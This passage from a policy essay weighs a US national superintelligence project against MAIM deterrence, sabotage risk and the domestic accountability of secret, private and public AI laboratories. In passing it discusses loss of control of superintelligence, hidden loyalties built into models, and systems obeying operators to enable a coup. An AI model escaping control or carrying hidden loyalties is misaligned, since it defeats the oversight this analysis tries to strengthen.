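Poor visibility could also lead a state to attack too early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes, and *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM, but it also strengthens the case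 against a national project, which would add to the danger.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model, replace damaged equipment or move the work elsewhere. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. He concedes that the sample is small, and a game is only weak evidence of what governments would do.

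Delay alone may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs *C*, success would be worth *V*, and sabotage defeats the project with probability *q*. Trying is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *C*. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work at least 99% of the time to make trying not worthwhile. A cautious government might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work, as Abecassis notes. Otherwise the threat has to include punishment beyond the loss of the project, which makes escalation more likely.

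Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Early attacks would show that rivals were serious. Protecting the project would use up money that could have gone to research, and might push the state towards less dangerous methods. If the state refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intent and could consider what to do next. This claim is more modest, and easier to believe, than the claim that rivals will cripple any bid for monopoly before it nears completion. A project that had to work under such pressure might lose much of the lead it was supposed to secure.

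Katzke and Futerman treat theft as an alternative to attack. But a reader defending *Superintelligence Strategy* in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

### Would China attack a nuclear power?

China would also have to be willing to attack the United States. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

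Hendrycks and Khoja answer this only indirectly. They argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, that sabotage would be self-defence, and that norms will change once governments understand the stakes. They say MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But they also cite the US threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as an example of successful deterrence. If that threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too. Their comparison with Iran has a similar weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

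Rendall and colleagues also doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to a preventive war, because it does not yet exist and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the US going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy, according to AI Frontiers, put the chance of nuclear escalation at between one in three and even. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if they could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. An AI race would also make a war over Taiwan more likely, since Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

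*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. The risk depends heavily on how leaders expect AGI to change the balance of power. Discussing a later version of the study, the newsletter Import AI warned that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack. MAIM has the same problem, because it can deter only leaders who take superintelligence seriously, and those are also the leaders with a reason to strike.

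Nuclear analogies may encourage that kind of thinking. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch or a company head who can release a model. It fails in other respects, since companies release AI models for anyone to use, which no government has ever done with nuclear weapons. That difference is a problem for MAIM because a rival that attacked an American data centre might shut down services that millions of people rely on, and few outsiders would see the attack as self-defence.

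Delaney (2025) puts rough numbers on the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China will delay US development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

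For a national project, other combinations of these figures matter more. The first two imply a 42% chance that China sets the US back by six months or more. All three imply about a 17% chance that China does so and the US refuses to back down. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges they are linked, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to fight back. But someone who thinks MAIM will probably fail can still believe that a national project carries a serious risk of war.

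### If MAIM fails

MAIM works only if China makes credible threats and the US gives way to them. The critique of a national project can hold even if MAIM fails, as long as a dangerous reaction is likely enough to outweigh what the project might gain. How much of the critique still holds depends on why MAIM fails.

If sabotage only causes delay, the US would fund a slower project under constant attack, and its lead might be too small to leave time for safety. The critique is strongest if each side misjudges what the other will tolerate, because the project could then cause the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Covert sabotage makes such misjudgements more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had compromised its systems.

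The critique is weakest if China does nothing, either because its leaders do not believe in superintelligence or because they fear American retaliation. The US might then finish the project. Wildeford and Delaney say the US need not accept MAIM at all. It could protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten severe retaliation. This would be risky but would keep a decisive victory possible. If China did not stop the project, the argument against it would have to rest on loss of control and on the power the project would give to whoever ran it.

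Rendall and colleagues give some reason to expect a muted reaction, at least at first. They see little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is racing to superintelligence, and neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The US has loosened some limits on advanced chip sales to China. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so they are not new to the debate, but their reading of China agrees with Chan's testimony. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

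Superintelligence Strategy recommends that the US share what it learns about keeping AI systems under control, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains from a rival losing control of a superintelligence, so the US would have reason to do this even if no country could credibly threaten sabotage.

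## What racing, secrecy and concentrated power mean for accountability

Katzke and Futerman argue that a third danger would remain even if the US built superintelligence without provoking a war and kept it under control. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat any foreign army would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the US. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the "goodwill and competence" of a few people.

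### From advantage abroad to power at home

Military strength against other countries does not always bring power at home. Nuclear weapons made the US far stronger than most other countries, but they would be little help in a coup, because nobody can govern a city by threatening to destroy it. The armed forces could overpower any opponent inside the country, but a coup needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse.

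Superintelligence would remove that protection if it could do the work of those soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever was operating it. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that it could do the work. Katzke and Futerman want a system that would put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, like a soldier refusing an illegal order. Someone would still have to choose those principles and check that the system followed them, and a race might leave too little time for either. Katzke and Futerman also suspect that no institution could restrain such a powerful system, in which case the best outcome might be a benevolent despot.

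This argument applies to anyone who builds such a system. Katzke and Futerman list "one company" as a possible controller, alongside a project leader or part of the national security establishment, so they have not shown that private laboratories are safer. Aschenbrenner used a similar fear to argue for government control. But the nuclear chain of command he trusts is designed to prevent a launch without the president's order, and it does much less to restrain the president.

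### Haste, secrecy and control

Accountability here means that voters, legislators, courts and the press can learn what a project is doing, demand reasons for it, and correct or stop it. Katzke and Futerman say that a project racing to build AGI would move fast, work in secret and give the public no say. Haste, secrecy and concentrated control each weaken accountability in a different way.

Racing leaves too little time for deliberation. A congressional inquiry takes months and a lawsuit can take years. If AI systems compressed a decade of research into a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a court might rule on a model that its developers had already replaced several times. A national project could also make it harder to slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative research note, points out that a government that had justified centralisation as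 necessary to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Secrecy deprives people of the information they need to object. Legislators with security clearances can make up for some of this, but they cannot tell voters what they have learned or call on outside experts to challenge the project's claims.

Concentrated control makes even a well-informed public less able to act. Governments normally depend on people who can withhold their cooperation, such as soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers. A government that could replace most of them with AI would have less reason to obey a court or accept defeat in an election. Ending the race would allow more time and openness, but it would not solve this problem, because even a slow, public project would give someone control of a decisive weapon.

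*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says much less about domestic power. It warns that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but mentions this as one possible result of a strategic monopoly and soon returns to relations between states. A table sorts policies into low, medium and high control, with nationalisation under "High Control". The paper prefers the medium option of light-touch legislation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability. It does not explain how such laws would restrain a company that had gained a decisive advantage.

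Hendrycks and colleagues' most original suggestion is to give each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could use the share or lease it to others. They compare this to workers' power to withhold their labour, and think it would last longer than cash payments, which a government could stop. The scheme would work only if whoever ran the data centres continued to honour the keys. A government or company that no longer feared the public could replace the chips or invalidate the keys.

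### What China could see and voters could not

Katzke and Futerman say that a project would be too large to hide from China but would go ahead in secret. These claims are compatible because a project's existence can be visible while its decisions remain hidden. Satellites can find a giant data centre, but they cannot show whether a safety test has failed, who overruled the engineers, or whose orders the finished system will follow.

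China can use its intelligence agencies to find out what it needs to know, which is roughly how close the project is to success. American voters need to know what decisions the government makes about the project, and they rely on the disclosures that the law requires. Under the inspections that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, Chinese officials might learn things about a US project that most members of Congress did not know.

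The original Manhattan Project shows how wide that gap can be. Its first money came from funds that President Roosevelt controlled. The Army then paid for it from general appropriations whose headings did not mention an atomic bomb. By early 1944 the sums were too large to pass without explanation, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed three House leaders, who agreed to get the money through without revealing its purpose. A few Senate leaders heard about the project that summer. Most other members of Congress voted for a programme that cost about $2 billion without knowing what it was.

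Harry Truman came across the project in 1943 while chairing a Senate committee investigating war spending. He asked about a huge plant in Washington State but dropped the inquiry at Stimson's request. When he became vice-president in January 1945, he still hadn't been properly briefed, though Soviet intelligence had long known about the project. Stimson told him a little on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died, and gave him a full account on 25 April together with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The US bombed Hiroshima less than four months later.

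The scientists knew more than Congress but had little influence over how the government used the bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the Interim Committee, a civilian-led body that advised the president on nuclear matters in 1945. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and it did not have to follow their recommendations. Many of their colleagues disagreed with them about using the bomb against Japan and said so in the Franck Report and a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, but neither changed the decision.

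War made this secrecy easier, partly because newspapers had accepted voluntary censorship. Congress has also strengthened its oversight of secret programmes since then, including by creating permanent intelligence committees. But the law still allows the defence secretary to limit reports on the most sensitive military programmes to a few senior legislators, which is close to what Stimson did in 1944.

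Congress regained much of its authority over the bomb in 1946, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a joint committee to supervise it. It could do so because the bomb had not given anyone power over Congress. If superintelligence gave its controllers that power, legislators could not count on correcting their mistakes afterwards.

### How private laboratories answer to the public

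Private labs are secretive too. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. But he can quote an Anthropic researcher who publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and another who resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Staff on a classified project could go to prison for revealing the evidence behind such a warning.

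The main federal arrangement for overseeing these companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

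The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

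An auditor that a company chooses and pays has some reason to please that company. The planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which would help against loss of control, but they would not stop executives from misusing a model that did exactly what they told it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to answer its questions. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Unlike the accord, these demands have legal force. But consumer protection law mainly covers unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, and it gives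 the FTC no general authority to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence or who should command it.

Outside experts can sometimes see more than the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to evaluate their frontier models, and Hastings-Woodhouse likens this work to an external audit. But a company that invites testers may limit what they can examine or publish, and the public could then get a conclusion without the evidence for it.

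Existing law already gives the government considerable power over these companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The act also authorises the DX ratings that the USCC wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse says that, read literally, it might let the president both compel companies to accept defence contracts and take control of so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

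The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The dispute shows how vulnerable a private laboratory is to official pressure, but also why a separate company can be a useful check, because Anthropic could refuse in public and take the government to court. If the same disagreement had arisen inside a secret government project, the public would probably not have heard about it.

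The table compares these private arrangements with two kinds of government project. One is a secret project like the wartime Manhattan Project, but under today's rules on classified work. The other is a public laboratory, a hypothetical case in which Congress debates the laboratory's purpose and writes strong safeguards into law.

| | Secret crash project | Private laboratories, December 2026 | Openly legislated public laboratory |
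|---|---|---|---|
| **Voters** | May know it exists, but not what it decides | See products and some incidents; can vote for regulation but not for company leaders | Know its aims and budget; can vote out the politicians responsible |
| **Congress** | A few members get full briefings | Can investigate and legislate, but the accord is voluntary | Sets its powers and budget; can audit or close it |
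| **Courts** | Secrecy blocks many cases | Can hear cases against companies and against government coercion | Can enforce the law that created it |
| **Press** | Relies on leaks, which may be crimes | Can talk to staff and read company reports, with gaps | Can attend hearings and request records |
| **Staff** | Can object internally; risk prosecution if they go public | Can resign and speak, within confidentiality rules | Have protected ways to object, inside and outside |

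Private laboratories are clearly more accountable than a secret crash project, mainly because more people can find out about a problem and object. An open public laboratory could do better than either, but it would have to publish a great deal about its work, which would be difficult if the government also wanted to keep that work from China.

### Could a public laboratory do better?

In 2026 several writers called for public ownership of AI companies, for reasons different from the USCC's. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. The companies' research would move to something like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data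 centres.

Schneier and Sanders want these laboratories to make useful AI and give up the pursuit of AGI, so their plan is nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project. It would remove the main reason for haste and much of the reason for secrecy. But national laboratories are not necessarily open. Much of the work at Los Alamos, for example, is classified. A later government could also keep the staff and computers and change the goal.

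Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without compensating their owners. He regards this as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. That would be an odd way to give power to the public, because the act gives its powers to the president, and Ackerman himself worries that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Owners would also have strong grounds to sue. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

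Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings in AI companies. Thierer criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, as well as reported talks between Trump administration officials and the companies about federal stakes. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technologies deserved support, harming innovation and free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is reasonable for ordinary AI products, but it is weaker if one company is about to gain a decisive military advantage, because competition would no longer restrain that company.

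Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but sets out safeguards in case it does. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve large new training runs and the project's own use of its most advanced models. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would make binding decisions.

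A special inspector general could investigate the project from within. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from above. Staff could also challenge safety decisions anonymously through a representative. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a risk nobody has seen before. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

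These measures would have given the dissenting scientists of 1945 far more influence over safety but less over the bomb's use, because the board would judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others. The board could therefore approve a system that worked perfectly and that a president then used to stay in office. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that concentrated power needs serious attention but leaves it outside the report's scope.

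Safeguards inside the government can also disappear quickly. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's. Forethought argues more generally that a single project's checks and balances would be a matter of policy, and so easier to abandon than competition between several projects. Rival developers have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely. A single project would face neither pressure. Someone could also more easily build hidden loyalties into its models, because fewer independent experts could detect them.

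Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. It also considers ways to make a single project safer, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or banning it from political lobbying, but asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules. The same question applies to a company that has pulled far ahead of its competitors, because laboratories can check one another only while they remain close. Whether the leader is public or private, Congress would need to set binding limits while it could still enforce them.
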